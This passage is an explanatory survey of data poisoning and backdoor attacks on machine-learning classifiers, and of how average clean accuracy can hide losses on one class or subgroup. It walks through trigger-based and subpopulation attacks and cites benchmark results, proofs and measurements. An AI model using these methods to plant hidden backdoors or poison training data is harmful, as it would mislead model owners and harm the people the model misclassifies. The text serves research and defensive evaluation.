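# Class and subgroup harm hidden by clean accuracy after data poisoning

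## How an average can hide harm to one class or group

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. The attacker wants the model to make certain mistakes in use, preferably without its owner noticing. Owners and researchers mostly judge a model by its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test examples across all classes that it classifies correctly. A poisoned model can score almost as well on this measure as an unpoisoned one and still misclassify half of one class, or most of the people in one small group. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether attackers or defenders cause most of the harm.

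### Classifiers and poisoned data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Given a photograph, it computes a score for each class, such as aeroplane, cat or dog, and returns the class with the highest score. All possible inputs can be treated as points in a space, which the classifier divides into regions belonging to different classes. The decision boundary is the border between these regions, where two classes tie for the highest score.

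The model learns these borders from training data, a set of examples that a developer gathers, each labeled with its class. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the average error on the examples. As a result, a change that makes the model worse on a few unusual examples but better on many common ones counts as an improvement.

Anyone who can add examples to the training data can move the borders, because the algorithm minimises error over clean and poisoned examples alike. Adding examples is often not hard. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues point out in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) that OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and that Google trains word-prediction models on data from Android phones. An attacker could therefore add examples using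 a few Reddit accounts or a few phones.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate attacks, which NIST classifies as "availability poisoning", degrade the whole model so that nobody can use it. In an early example, researchers filled spam messages with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on them began to block more legitimate mail. Targeted attacks change the model's answer on one or a few test examples chosen in advance. Subpopulation attacks aim at a set of naturally similar examples, such as people who share certain attributes, including examples the attacker has never seen.

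In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples, and the model learns to associate the trigger with a class the attacker chose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example, a classifier that reads street signs correctly but labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a particular sticker on it. Here the stop sign class is the source class, the true class of the inputs to be misclassified, and the speed limit class is the target class, the one the attacker wants them assigned to. Many backdoors have no particular source class, and the model assigns any input with the trigger to the target class.

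Jagielski and colleagues describe all of these attacks by two sets of examples, those on which the attacker wants errors and those on which the attacker wants no change. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants errors on inputs with the trigger and no change on the entire ordinary data distribution, so any harm to a class on clean inputs is an unwanted side effect. In a subpopulation attack, the attacker intends that harm, and the errors occur without a trigger.

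Attacks also differ in whether they make the labels wrong. Dirty-label poisoning gives the poisoned examples wrong labels, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign with a sticker on it. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the examples, and every label still looks right. NIST considers the clean-label setting more realistic because attackers often cannot control the labels (anti-virus tools, for instance, may label the malware files that an attacker submits), though such attacks typically need more poisoned data. The size of a class can also limit how much data they poison. In *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on defences against backdoors, Abad, Krček and colleagues tested one clean-label attack and could not match the amounts of poison they had used elsewhere, because poisoning every image of one class in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, alters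 only 1% of the data. A poisoning rate that is small for the whole data set can therefore cover every example the model has for learning a class.

### What the measures count

Suppose a test set holds ten classes of 1,000 images each, and a model classifies all of them correctly. After poisoning, the model labels 500 of the 1,000 cat images as dogs and makes no other mistakes. Clean accuracy falls by 5 percentage points (pp), from 100% to 95%.

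Class accuracy, also known as recall, is the share of a class's own test examples that the model classifies correctly. It has dropped to 50% for cats but is still 100% for dogs. Class precision is the share of examples assigned to a class that really belong to it. For dogs, it has fallen to 67%, because the model now labels 1,500 examples as dogs, including the misclassified cats, and only 1,000 of them are dogs. Checking only the class accuracy of dogs would miss this change, even though a user who relies on the answer "dog" is now wrong a third of the time.

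For groups that are not classes, researchers often use worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among a set of groups fixed beforehand. The groups may be demographic, or combinations of a class with some attribute. Because the metric is a minimum, high accuracy on other groups cannot hide a low result. However, it can miss damage to groups that started with higher accuracy. If a model starts with 40% accuracy on one group and 90% on another, and poisoning lowers the second to 45%, worst-group accuracy stays at 40%. Finding the 45-percentage-point loss requires comparing each group's accuracy with its own accuracy before poisoning.

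None of these measures involves a trigger. Backdoors have a separate measure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered test inputs that the model gives the attacker's chosen label.

### Why papers report two numbers

Most papers on backdoors report clean accuracy and ASR, a practice that goes back to how Gu and colleagues first set up the problem. In their scenario, a user hires an outside party to train a model but does not fully trust that party, so the user accepts the model only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches some threshold. The threshold might come from a contract, from experience, or from a simpler model trained in-house. A dishonest trainer therefore wants the model to reach the threshold (measured by clean accuracy) and to get triggered inputs wrong (measured by ASR). Defence papers use the same two metrics, and a good defence lowers ASR while keeping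 clean accuracy high.

In that scenario the user checks only overall accuracy, so the attacker doesn't need to preserve anything else. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work on collaborative training in which an attacker with 10% of the training data made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time, but they dismiss the threat because a validation set would probably expose it. This is right for ten classes of equal size, where misclassifying nearly all of one class lowers overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points. With a hundred equal classes the drop is about 1 point, and a user whose accuracy threshold comes from a simpler in-house model would have no reason to object.

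The conventions are now part of the field's infrastructure. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, describe a public benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences and results for 11,492 pairings of the two; the journal version, *BackdoorBench* (2025), appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*. The benchmark has five metrics. Besides clean accuracy and ASR there is robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their original class, and there are two composite scores. One of these, the defense effectiveness rate (DER), is

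DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2,

with both falls written as fractions, so that DER runs from 0 to 1. The other composite replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy and treats clean accuracy in the same way. Take a defence that cuts ASR from 100% to zero on a 100-class task and in doing so ruins half of one class. Clean accuracy falls by 0.5 pp, and DER comes out at 0.9975. If small gains in the other classes make up the half point, DER is a perfect 1.

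BackdoorBench does include a confusion matrix, a table of how many examples of each class the model assigned to every class, and Wu and colleagues recommend it to see what each class contributes to the total. But it is one of 18 optional analysis tools and does not enter the scores. They conclude from their overview that most defences remove the backdoor without a large decline in clean accuracy, but this conclusion is about the average. The overview plots would look much the same if some of those defences had each sharply reduced accuracy on one class.

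This is understandable, because a single number per pairing makes a leaderboard possible, whereas class results on CIFAR-100 would require a hundred numbers per pairing. Many defence papers omit even overall clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues found that only about 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences report it, while about 65% and 80% report ASR. Some of this gap is legitimate, since a method that only flags suspicious inputs may have no modified model to test. Abad and colleagues' catalogue of metrics has no entry for accuracy by class. It includes precision and recall, but as measures of how well a defence finds poison.

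### The arithmetic of dilution and cancellation

How much an average can conceal follows from its definition. Let a test set contain N examples, nᵢ of them in class i, and let Aᵢ be the accuracy on class i. The model gets nᵢAᵢ examples of that class right. Adding up over the classes and dividing by N gives the overall accuracy:

A = Σ wᵢAᵢ, where wᵢ = nᵢ/N is the class's share of the test set.

Now compare two models on the same test set, say an honest one and a poisoned one, and write Rᵢ for the change in accuracy on class i. The shares do not change, so

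ΔA = Σ wᵢRᵢ.

The change in clean accuracy is the weighted sum of the changes in each class's accuracy. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) use this identity to separate two effects they call dilution and compensation.

Averaging dilutes a loss in one class even when no other class improves. If there are C classes of equal size and one loses d in accuracy while the rest stay the same, overall accuracy changes by ΔA = −d/C. The table gives ΔA for a class that loses half its accuracy and for one whose accuracy falls from 100% to zero, using four image sets common in this literature.

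| Test set | Classes | Fall in clean accuracy if one class loses 50 pp | Fall if one class loses 100 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 pp | 10 pp |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.5 pp | 1 pp |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.25 pp | 0.5 pp |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 0.05 pp | 0.1 pp |

On CIFAR-100, losing half a class affects only 50 of the 10,000 test images. The formula can also be used to work out the most that any class could have lost, given a published fall in clean accuracy. If clean accuracy fell by less than 1 pp and no class improved, no class in CIFAR-10 can have lost as much as 10 pp, but a class in CIFAR-100 could have been lost almost completely. Abad and colleagues criticise the field for relying on toy data, with over 73% of defences tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that also has ten classes. On this one point the small data sets have an advantage, because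 the average hides less harm to a single class than it does with the larger label sets closer to real use.

Gains in some classes can also cancel losses in others. If one class loses 20 pp and another of the same size gains 20 pp, ΔA is zero. The gains can be small and spread across many classes. With 100 classes of equal size, a gain of about 0.5 pp in each of 99 classes cancels a 50 pp loss in the remaining one.

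Gains in other classes can offset one class's loss only if those classes have enough errors left to correct. In Wu and colleagues' baseline runs, a standard image network reached 93.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.97% on CIFAR-100 with no attack. On CIFAR-10, nine classes would have to gain 5.6 pp each to offset a 50 pp loss in the tenth, which would mean correcting nearly every mistake the model still makes. On CIFAR-100, the other 99 classes would need to gain only about 0.5 pp each, and the average class has 29 pp of errors left. Cancellation, like dilution, is therefore mainly a danger on tasks with many classes, and more so where the model was mediocre to begin with. In one such case on CIFAR-100, reported by Song and colleagues, repairing a backdoored model raised clean accuracy by 0.72 pp while the worst-hit class lost about 25 pp.

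The same formula holds for any division of the test set into non-overlapping groups, not only classes. A 60 pp drop in accuracy on a group that makes up 1% of the test set lowers overall clean accuracy by 0.6 pp.

### Why a fairer average does not help much

Averaging per-class accuracies with equal weight makes rare classes count as much as common ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this average equals the overall accuracy because every class has the same number of test images.

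When class sizes differ, weighting classes equally changes which classes' losses are easiest to miss, but the average can still hide them. Equal weighting helps rare classes a little. Suppose a task has 100 classes and one of them supplies 0.2% of the test examples. If accuracy on that class falls by 50 pp, ordinary clean accuracy falls by 0.1 pp and the equal-weight average by 0.5 pp, which is five times as much but still easy to overlook. Equal weighting makes harm to a common class harder to see. If a class supplies 20% of the examples and loses 50 pp, ordinary clean accuracy falls by 10 pp, which is easy to notice, while the equal-weight average falls by only 0.5 pp. Under either weighting, gains in other classes can cancel the loss.

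Reporting accuracy for each class reveals harm to a whole class but can still hide harm to a group within it, because a class's accuracy is itself an average over the kinds of example the class contains. Jagielski and colleagues give the colour of cars in CIFAR-10 as an example of a distinction the labels don't capture. The test set has 1,000 pictures of cars. Suppose that 100 of them show green cars, and that accuracy on those falls by 60 pp. This group is again 1% of the data, so overall accuracy falls by 0.6 pp. Accuracy on the car class falls by 6 pp, which a careful reader might notice but might equally attribute to ordinary variation between training runs. If accuracy on cars of other colours rose by about 6.7 pp, accuracy on the class would not fall at all.

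Groups of people usually include members of more than one class. Jagielski and colleagues also use a census data set to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and they form groups from combinations of education, race and gender. Each group contains both high and low earners, so errors on its members can be spread over both classes and look minor in each. The data set has 48,843 records, but the experiments kept only combinations with between 10 and 100 data points. Each additional attribute multiplies the number of possible groups and makes them smaller, so no evaluator can list them all in advance. Worst-group accuracy therefore covers only the groups that someone defined.

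### Four views of the harm

The arithmetic shows that a model can have good average accuracy and still fail badly on one class or group. It doesn't show whether poisoning actually causes such failures, and researchers hold four views on that question.

Some researchers think an ordinary backdoor spares every class on clean inputs, because the model learns the trigger separately from its normal task. Others think that planting a backdoor moves the decision boundary near the source and target classes, so the model does worse on clean examples of those classes and the average hides it. A third group thinks the serious harm comes from attacks that target a subpopulation from the start and need no trigger. Still others argue that much of the damage comes from the defences, either repair or sanitisation. Repair changes a backdoored model to remove the backdoor. Sanitisation removes suspected poison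 from the training data, and can discard unusual but legitimate examples with it.

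## The view that ordinary backdoors spare every class

The view that ordinary backdoors spare every class depends on the model learning the trigger separately from what distinguishes, say, cats from dogs. If it does, its answers on clean inputs need not change in any class, and average accuracy would then not conceal damage to particular classes.

### A trigger detector beside the ordinary classifier

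Gu and colleagues begin by imagining a design with two networks. One classifies the image normally, and the other only detects the trigger. A final layer outputs the first network's answer unless the second detects the trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's class. On clean images, this design gives the same answers as an unpoisoned network, so every class keeps its accuracy.

The user chooses the architecture, so the attacker has to fit the backdoor into the weights of a single ordinary network. The argument therefore assumes spare capacity, meaning that the network has more parameters than its normal task needs and training can use some of them for the trigger. It also assumes that the trigger occupies a part of the input that clean data leave unused. Gu and colleagues experimented on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by lighting one or more pixels in the bottom right corner.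 They had checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so a detector for brightness there never responds to a clean digit.

The trained networks partly fit this picture. On MNIST, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to respond only to the trigger. They found no such filters in a network for US traffic signs, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present.

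Another of their experiments suggests that the separation was incomplete. They multiplied the input weights of those neurons by a constant and retrained the network's last layers on Swedish signs. Clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 68.3% with a factor of 20, and to 59.4% with a factor of 100. It would not have fallen if clean images had given these neurons no input.

### A case where both classes keep perfect accuracy

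Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) proved in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* that a backdoor can be harmless to clean inputs in at least one setting. Their classifier is linear and labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score ⟨w, x⟩ + b. The learning algorithm picks the maximum-margin classifier, whose border lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They show in Theorem 3.2 that, for some data distribution and trigger, poisoning a random quarter of each class produces a perfect backdoor with high probability.

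Two dimensions are enough for the proof. Clean positive examples lie within distance 1 of (10, 0), and clean negative ones within distance 1 of (−10, 0). The first coordinate determines the class and the second is noise, so a model trained on clean data learns weights w close to (1, 0). The attacker flips the labels of the chosen examples and replaces their second coordinate with 10 if the example was positive and −10 if it was negative. A classifier with w = (1, −2) and bias b = 0 then assigns all four clusters their training labels.

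| Training examples | Centre | Label in training | Score at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive | (10, 0) | +1 | 10 |
| Clean negative | (−10, 0) | −1 | −10 |
| Poisoned, originally positive | (10, 10) | −1 | −10 |
| Poisoned, originally negative | (−10, −10) | +1 | 10 |

Scores within a cluster differ from the value in the table by less than 2.3, so no example ends up on the wrong side.

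Jin and colleagues measure the attack by its targeted misclassification rate (TMR), the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly when clean and wrongly with the trigger:

TMR = (1/m) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] · 1[f(τ(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ].

Here m is the number of test inputs, f(x) is the model's answer, τ adds the trigger, and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The theorem gives a TMR of 1, which requires every clean input to be classified correctly, so both classes keep 100% accuracy.

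This is an existence proof, and it depends heavily on the chosen distribution, which has a direction that carries no information about the class. The two classes are equally common, and the attacker poisons the same share of each. The poisoning rate hardly matters, since the proof only requires the training set to contain at least one clean and one poisoned example of each class.

The distances matter because the backdoor moves the border even here. Without poison, the border passes 10 units from the centre of each clean class. With w = (1, −2), it passes 10/√5, or about 4.5 units, from each. No clean example is misclassified, because none lies more than 1 unit from its centre. If the centres were at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), with the same spread, and the trigger wrote 1.5 or −1.5, a straight border could still separate the clean classes. But no straight border would classify every possible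 clean and poisoned example correctly, so the model would have to make some mistakes, and some of them could be on clean inputs.

Jin and colleagues compare the unused dimension to the edge of a photograph, where many attacks place a patch and where the content usually has little effect on the class. But in their experiments with neural networks and such patches, accuracy on the source class fell as they added more poison.

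### Measurements of the target class

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct evidence for the view in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, where they measured accuracy on the target class separately. Their attack makes faint changes to some images of the target class, by default aeroplanes, and does not change their labels. In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, they altered 500 images, which is 1% of the training set and a tenth of its aeroplanes.

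| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after poisoning | Target-class accuracy, before → after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93% → 91% | 94% → 93% | 93% |
| VGG16 | 92% → 91% | 92% → 91% | 91% |
| WRN34-10 | 94% → 92% | 95% → 93% | 90% |

Yu and colleagues call both changes negligible, and target-class accuracy fell no more than average accuracy. Their fuller results cover two of the networks, three poisoning rates from 0.6% to 2%, and four trigger strengths. Across all 24 combinations, target-class accuracy stayed between 89% and 93%. The largest losses were 3 percentage points for VGG16 and 4 for ResNet18, both with the strongest trigger. Yu and colleagues also made each of the ten classes the target in turn and describe the results as quite uniform.

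In a further test, Yu and colleagues poisoned between 1,000 and 4,000 of the 5,000 aeroplane images, using nine triggers. With 4,000 poisoned, accuracy on aeroplanes was 87% to 89%, compared with 94% for the unpoisoned network, and overall accuracy was 88% to 90%. They attribute the small decline to the faintness of the changes. A model can still learn about aeroplanes from a slightly altered image with the right label, so this view is more likely to hold for clean-label poisoning than for dirty-label poisoning.

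Some evidence also supports the idea that the model learns the trigger as a separate feature. Yu and colleagues gave the poisoned networks the trigger patterns with no photograph underneath. In the 1% setting of the table, both networks they tested assigned every pattern to the target class.

These figures are averages of three runs, rounded to whole percentages, so a reported loss of 1 pp could be close to zero or close to 2 pp. They also cover only one class per attack. For ResNet18, clean accuracy fell by 2 pp, so the losses of the ten classes add up to about 20 pp. The target class accounts for about 1 pp of this, which leaves an average loss of about 2 pp in each of the other nine. One of those classes could have lost much more than the rest.

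The theory in the same paper doesn't settle this. Let α be the poisoned share of the target class. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

clean error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × error on the poisoned training set + terms that shrink as the training set grows.

The multiplier is about 4.2 when α is 0.1 and 12 when α is 0.8, so the guarantee weakens as fewer clean examples of the target class remain. It also applies only to the overall error, not to the error in any single class.

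### The class tables in the BadNets paper

Gu and colleagues had already published results by class in 2017. One of their attacks on MNIST made the model classify any digit with the trigger as the next digit up, so every class was both a source and a target. The attack barely changed the error on clean digits in any class. The average went from 0.50% to 0.48%, and the largest rise was from 0.20% to 0.40% for the digit 4, or about two more misclassified test images.

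Their results on US traffic signs are less favourable. The model had three classes, and the attack made it classify stop signs that had a sticker on them as speed limit signs. The table gives accuracy on clean images for the unpoisoned model and for three poisoned models, each trained with a different sticker.

| Class | Unpoisoned | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (source) | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
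| Speed limit (target) | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Warning | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |

The target class, speed limit signs, lost accuracy every time, by 5.4, 12.0 and 3.6 pp. Gu and colleagues comment only on the average accuracies, which they call comparable to the unpoisoned model's. The average rose with the flower sticker. The published averages fit a test set of roughly 30% stop signs, 23% speed limit signs and 47% warning signs. With these shares, the flower sticker model's loss on speed limit signs lowered the average by about 0.8 pp, while its gain on warning signs raised it by about 1.0 pp.

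The backdoor may not explain all of this. When Gu and colleagues trained a model to give stickered signs a random wrong label, so that no class was the target, accuracy on clean speed limit signs still fell by 5.1 pp, more than on warning signs. Perhaps this class was fragile. Class accuracies also varied a lot between their models. After retraining on Swedish signs, the backdoored network was 13.7 pp better than the unpoisoned one on mandatory signs and 4.6 pp worse on warning signs. Some of the differences on US signs could likewise be due to chance. Still, the table doesn't support the claim that the backdoor spared every class.

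### Recent results that give only averages

Many newer results that seem to support the view don't include accuracy for individual classes. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks in which a single trigger sends different source classes to different target classes. This is a harder test of spare capacity than an ordinary backdoor, because the model must recognise the original class as well as the trigger to choose the target class. Even so, with 0.2% to 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, average clean accuracy stayed within 0.4 pp of the unpoisoned model's 91.7%, but one of the ten classes could still have lost 4 pp or more.

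Two papers from 2026 also report clean performance as an average. *Checkerboard* presents a clean-label attack that poisons only 20 CIFAR-10 images. It reports a mean clean accuracy of 94.43%, averaged over the ten classes and over ten attacks, one for each target class. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* describes experiments that put the trigger on one class at a time, at poisoning rates of 10% to 40%. For clean data, it plots an average F1-score, which combines precision and recall.

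*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) accounts for differences between classes when it measures the attack. A model trained on correct labels still classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of trucks with the trigger as deer. The paper therefore treats these rates as a floor for the attack success rate (ASR) of each class pair. However, it measures clean accuracy over the whole test set, as is usual.

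### Conditions for the view to hold

The poisoning rate has to be low both overall and within each affected class. Yu and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-100, altering 400 of the 500 training images in one class, or 0.8% of the training set. Clean accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. One class out of a hundred can account for at most 1 percentage point of that drop, so other classes must have lost accuracy too. It isn't clear that the backdoor itself was responsible, because accuracy was just as low (71%) in a run with a weaker trigger whose attack success rate was only 4%. Still, the attack left the poisoned class with very few clean images, and Yu and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

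The trigger must also differ from the features that distinguish the classes. A lit corner on MNIST meets this condition almost perfectly. A sticker on a traffic sign, which appears at many sizes and angles, probably does not, which may be one reason the two experiments' results differed so much. Wang and colleagues found that small local patches reached an ASR of about 90% with 0.1% of the data poisoned, while patterns blended over the whole image stayed below 80%. They attribute the gap to the blended patterns interfering with the clean features. This evidence is only indirect because it concerns ASR, not accuracy on clean images.

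Finally, the classes need to be of similar size. Speed limit signs, which lost the most in the BadNets experiments, were apparently the smallest of the three classes. Real data sets can be far more uneven. In GTSRB, a German traffic sign set that Jin and colleagues used, classes range from 150 to 1,500 training images. Poisoning 0.5% of its 26,640 training images alters 133 of them, which would be 9% of the largest class or 89% of the smallest if they all came from that class. Yu and colleagues' measurements of the target class come from CIFAR-10, where every class has 5,000 training images.

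## The view that backdoors move the boundary around the source and target classes

In Gu and colleagues' experiments with US traffic signs, accuracy on clean images of speed limit signs fell with every sticker they used as the trigger. Some researchers would expect such losses because they think a model cannot completely separate the trigger from the classes it links.

This view holds that a backdoored model assigns more of the input space to the target class, and that some real, unmodified images lie in the added part. Researchers have tested the first claim, about geometry, much more thoroughly than the second, about accuracy.

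### How mislabelled source images pull the border

A dirty-label attack might put a small patch on some photographs of aeroplanes and label them "bird". The model can then learn from both the aeroplane and the patch in each image.

By its last layer, a network has turned an image into a list of numbers, its features, written h. It then computes a score w_k · h + b_k for each class k, where w_k and b_k are learned parameters. Suppose that a poisoned image has features h = a + t, where a comes from the aeroplane and t from the patch, and that the two are at right angles. As long as the model still classifies this image as an aeroplane, each training step on it lowers the aeroplane score and raises the bird score. For the poisoned image, the lead of "aeroplane" over "bird" shrinks in proportion to |a|² + |t|². For a clean aeroplane with the features a, it shrinks in proportion to |a|². The clean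 image therefore receives a share

|a|² / (|a|² + |t|²)

of the change. If the patch and the aeroplane produce equally strong features, the share is a half. If t is three times as long as a, it is a tenth. A faint trigger drags clean aeroplanes along more than a conspicuous one does.

Clean aeroplanes with the right label push the border back. Over many steps, the model can fit both sets of images by relying on the patch alone, which is what the view that backdoors spare every class predicts. But the push from a clean image is strong only while the model gets it wrong or nearly wrong, and its total strength depends on how many clean aeroplanes there are. With a weak patch, or many poisoned aeroplanes for each clean one, the border may settle closer to the aeroplanes than it otherwise would. The images most at risk are those that already looked a little like birds. (This is a simplified account,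 since the earlier layers also change during training.)

### How poison displaces good examples of the target class

Poison can also harm the target class by replacing its clean images. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) used this kind of replacement in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. In one set-up with photographs of five kinds of flower, they replaced 71 of 710 daisies with 71 images of other flowers, each with a trigger added and the label "daisy". The originals of those images stayed in their own classes. The poison made up only 1.8% of the whole data set, but the model had a tenth fewer daisies to learn from, and a tenth of the images labelled "daisy" showed other flowers.

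Truong and colleagues chose this design to keep every class the same size, so that imbalance could not affect the results. Many dirty-label attacks change the class sizes. For example, Jin and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 as birds, which left 4,000 images labelled "aeroplane" and 6,000 labelled "bird". A classifier trained on data like this tends to favour the larger class in doubtful cases, whatever the patch does.

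It isn't clear how much displacement matters at ordinary poisoning rates. Truong and colleagues trained 180 models across three architectures, four kinds of trigger and every choice of target class, and found only a minimal gap between accuracy on poisoned and on clean validation images. They concluded that poisoned models are hard to spot from performance alone. However, they averaged accuracy over the classes, so a modest loss in the target class could have gone unnoticed. Losing a tenth of its clean examples probably does a large class little harm, but a small class can easily lose most of its clean examples, which would do more harm.

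### How a shortcut enlarges the target region

The trigger works because training gives its features a large weight in favour of the target class. Researchers call this a shortcut, because a small change to almost any input is then enough to produce the target label. Inputs that only partly resemble the trigger also activate the shortcut. A blur, a reflection or a blend of two photographs may happen to produce some of the same features and raise the target class's score.

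The region that the model assigns to the target class should therefore grow, mainly in the direction of the trigger, and the boundary may barely move in other directions.

### Evidence that the target region grows

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, made this growth visible. They took three clean images, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and considered the flat plane that passes through all three. Every point on this plane is a mixture of the form

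x₁ + u(x₂ − x₁) + v(x₃ − x₁),

where u and v are numbers. They laid a grid of 100 by 100 points over the plane, asked the model to classify each point, and coloured the grid by the answers. In an unpoisoned model, the classes of the three images covered large areas. In most backdoored models those areas shrank and the target label surrounded them. On CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the target label took up as much as 80% to 90% of the plotted area.

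The difference was large enough to use for detecting backdoored models. Su and colleagues measured the share of each plot that belonged to the classes of the three clean images, averaged over 20 plots per model. The AUROC of this measure, averaged over seven attacks, was between 0.89 and 0.98 on the four data sets they used. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more abnormal than a randomly chosen clean one, and guessing would give 0.5.

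WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, was an exception, as the clean images' classes covered more of the plot than in an unpoisoned model. Blended, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, did not show the effect on another measure, based on how concentrated the labels are. The effect was also weaker when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, compared with 10% in the main experiments. That matters because the best evidence that backdoors are harmless, from Yu and colleagues, comes mostly from poisoning rates of about 1%.

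Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, approached the question from inside the network. They worked with the features just before the last layer, and for each class k they looked for the smallest single shift s that moves every clean example into that class:

minimise ½|s|² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s + hᵢ) ≥ 0 for every clean example i and every other class j.

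Here hᵢ is the feature list of example i. The condition is that after the shift, class k scores at least as high as every other class on every example. Iwahana and colleagues then standardised the lengths of these shifts by subtracting the mean over the classes and dividing by the standard deviation. A very negative value means the class is unusually easy to reach. They tested six attacks, each poisoning 10% of the data to make the model classify inputs from all other classes as one target class.

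| Data set | Classes | Lowest value in an unpoisoned model | Value for the target class, across six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 |
| GTSRB | 43 | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 |

In every case the target class was the easiest to reach, by a wide margin. The rows are not comparable because the lowest possible value depends on the number of classes, and is −3 for ten classes. WaNet and the blended trigger, which were exceptions in the boundary plots, fit the pattern here, with values of −2.91 and −2.60 on CIFAR-10. So the target class can become easier to reach in the network's features even when a plot of mixed photographs does not show the usual change.

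### Whether clean images lie in the added region

A larger target region harms a class only if some of that class's real images fall inside it. Most of the area in the boundary plots is far from any real image. Su and colleagues extended their plots by a factor of five in each direction. If this means adding five times the triangle's own width and height on every side, the triangle between the three photographs fills less than half a percent of the plot. Much of the rest consists of images that no camera could produce. If a pixel has brightness 100 in one photograph and 200 in another, going five times as far in the same direction gives 600, but the maximum is 255. A model could assign the target label to all these points and still classify every real photograph correctly.

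The shift that Iwahana and colleagues measured has a similar limitation. It closely resembles the change that the real trigger causes in the network's features, so it shows that the target class is close in the trigger's direction. But clean images may vary very little in that direction. This was the case in Jin and colleagues' linear example, where the border moved without crossing a single clean example.

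Whether a backdoor moves the boundary for ordinary images should depend on how much those images resemble the trigger. Few photographs contain a coloured three-by-three-pixel patch by accident, but reflections are more common. In *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) used the kind of reflection seen in pictures taken through glass as their trigger. They added reflections from a varied set of 200 pictures to images of the target class, without changing the labels. With less than 3.27% of the training data poisoned, the models gave the target label to at least 75% of test images with such reflections.

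A photograph taken through a shop window may contain a reflection similar to the trigger with no attacker involved, and the model might then assign the photograph to the target class. Liu and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy on clean test images, but a test set with few reflections could not reveal this problem.

A theoretical argument by Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, suggests that few clean images are affected. It starts from the idea that classes form dense clusters in the network's features, with sparsely populated space between them. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average features of two classes. The ambiguous band between them is the set of points z for which

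|(z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)| ≤ ε,

which is a thin slab around the midpoint. Suppose that an attacker relabels k training examples from the band between a source class and the target class, and that training moves the model's parameters by at most ρ as a result. Proposition 1 then has two parts:

- The model assigns a point from the band to the target class with probability at least 1 − ξ, where ξ shrinks exponentially as k grows.
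- The model classifies a clean example correctly with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is at most proportional to ρ.

As written, the bound on clean accuracy would guarantee nearly perfect accuracy whenever the parameters barely change, which cannot be true of a model that made mistakes before the attack. It makes more sense as a limit on the errors the attack adds.

Even then, it limits only the average over all classes. The other half of the proposition implies that nearly everything in the band goes to the target class, including source-class images that used to be on the correct side of the border. If the source class is small, those images could be a large share of it, and the proposition has no term for that share.

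The experiments in the same paper do not settle the question either. Feng and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of the training data (five images in CIFAR-10). When they optimised the trigger on the same kind of network and data as the victim's, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within 0.3 pp of the unpoisoned model's for all three convolutional networks. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell by 2.2 to 7.6 pp across their settings for the same three networks, although the paper's text describes clean accuracy as virtually unchanged. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a fall of 7.6 pp must involve at least 16 of them, far more than a shifted border between one source class and one target class would affect. Transformer networks lost no more than 1.5 pp on the same data, so the architecture also seems to matter.

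### Class accuracy as the amount of poison grows

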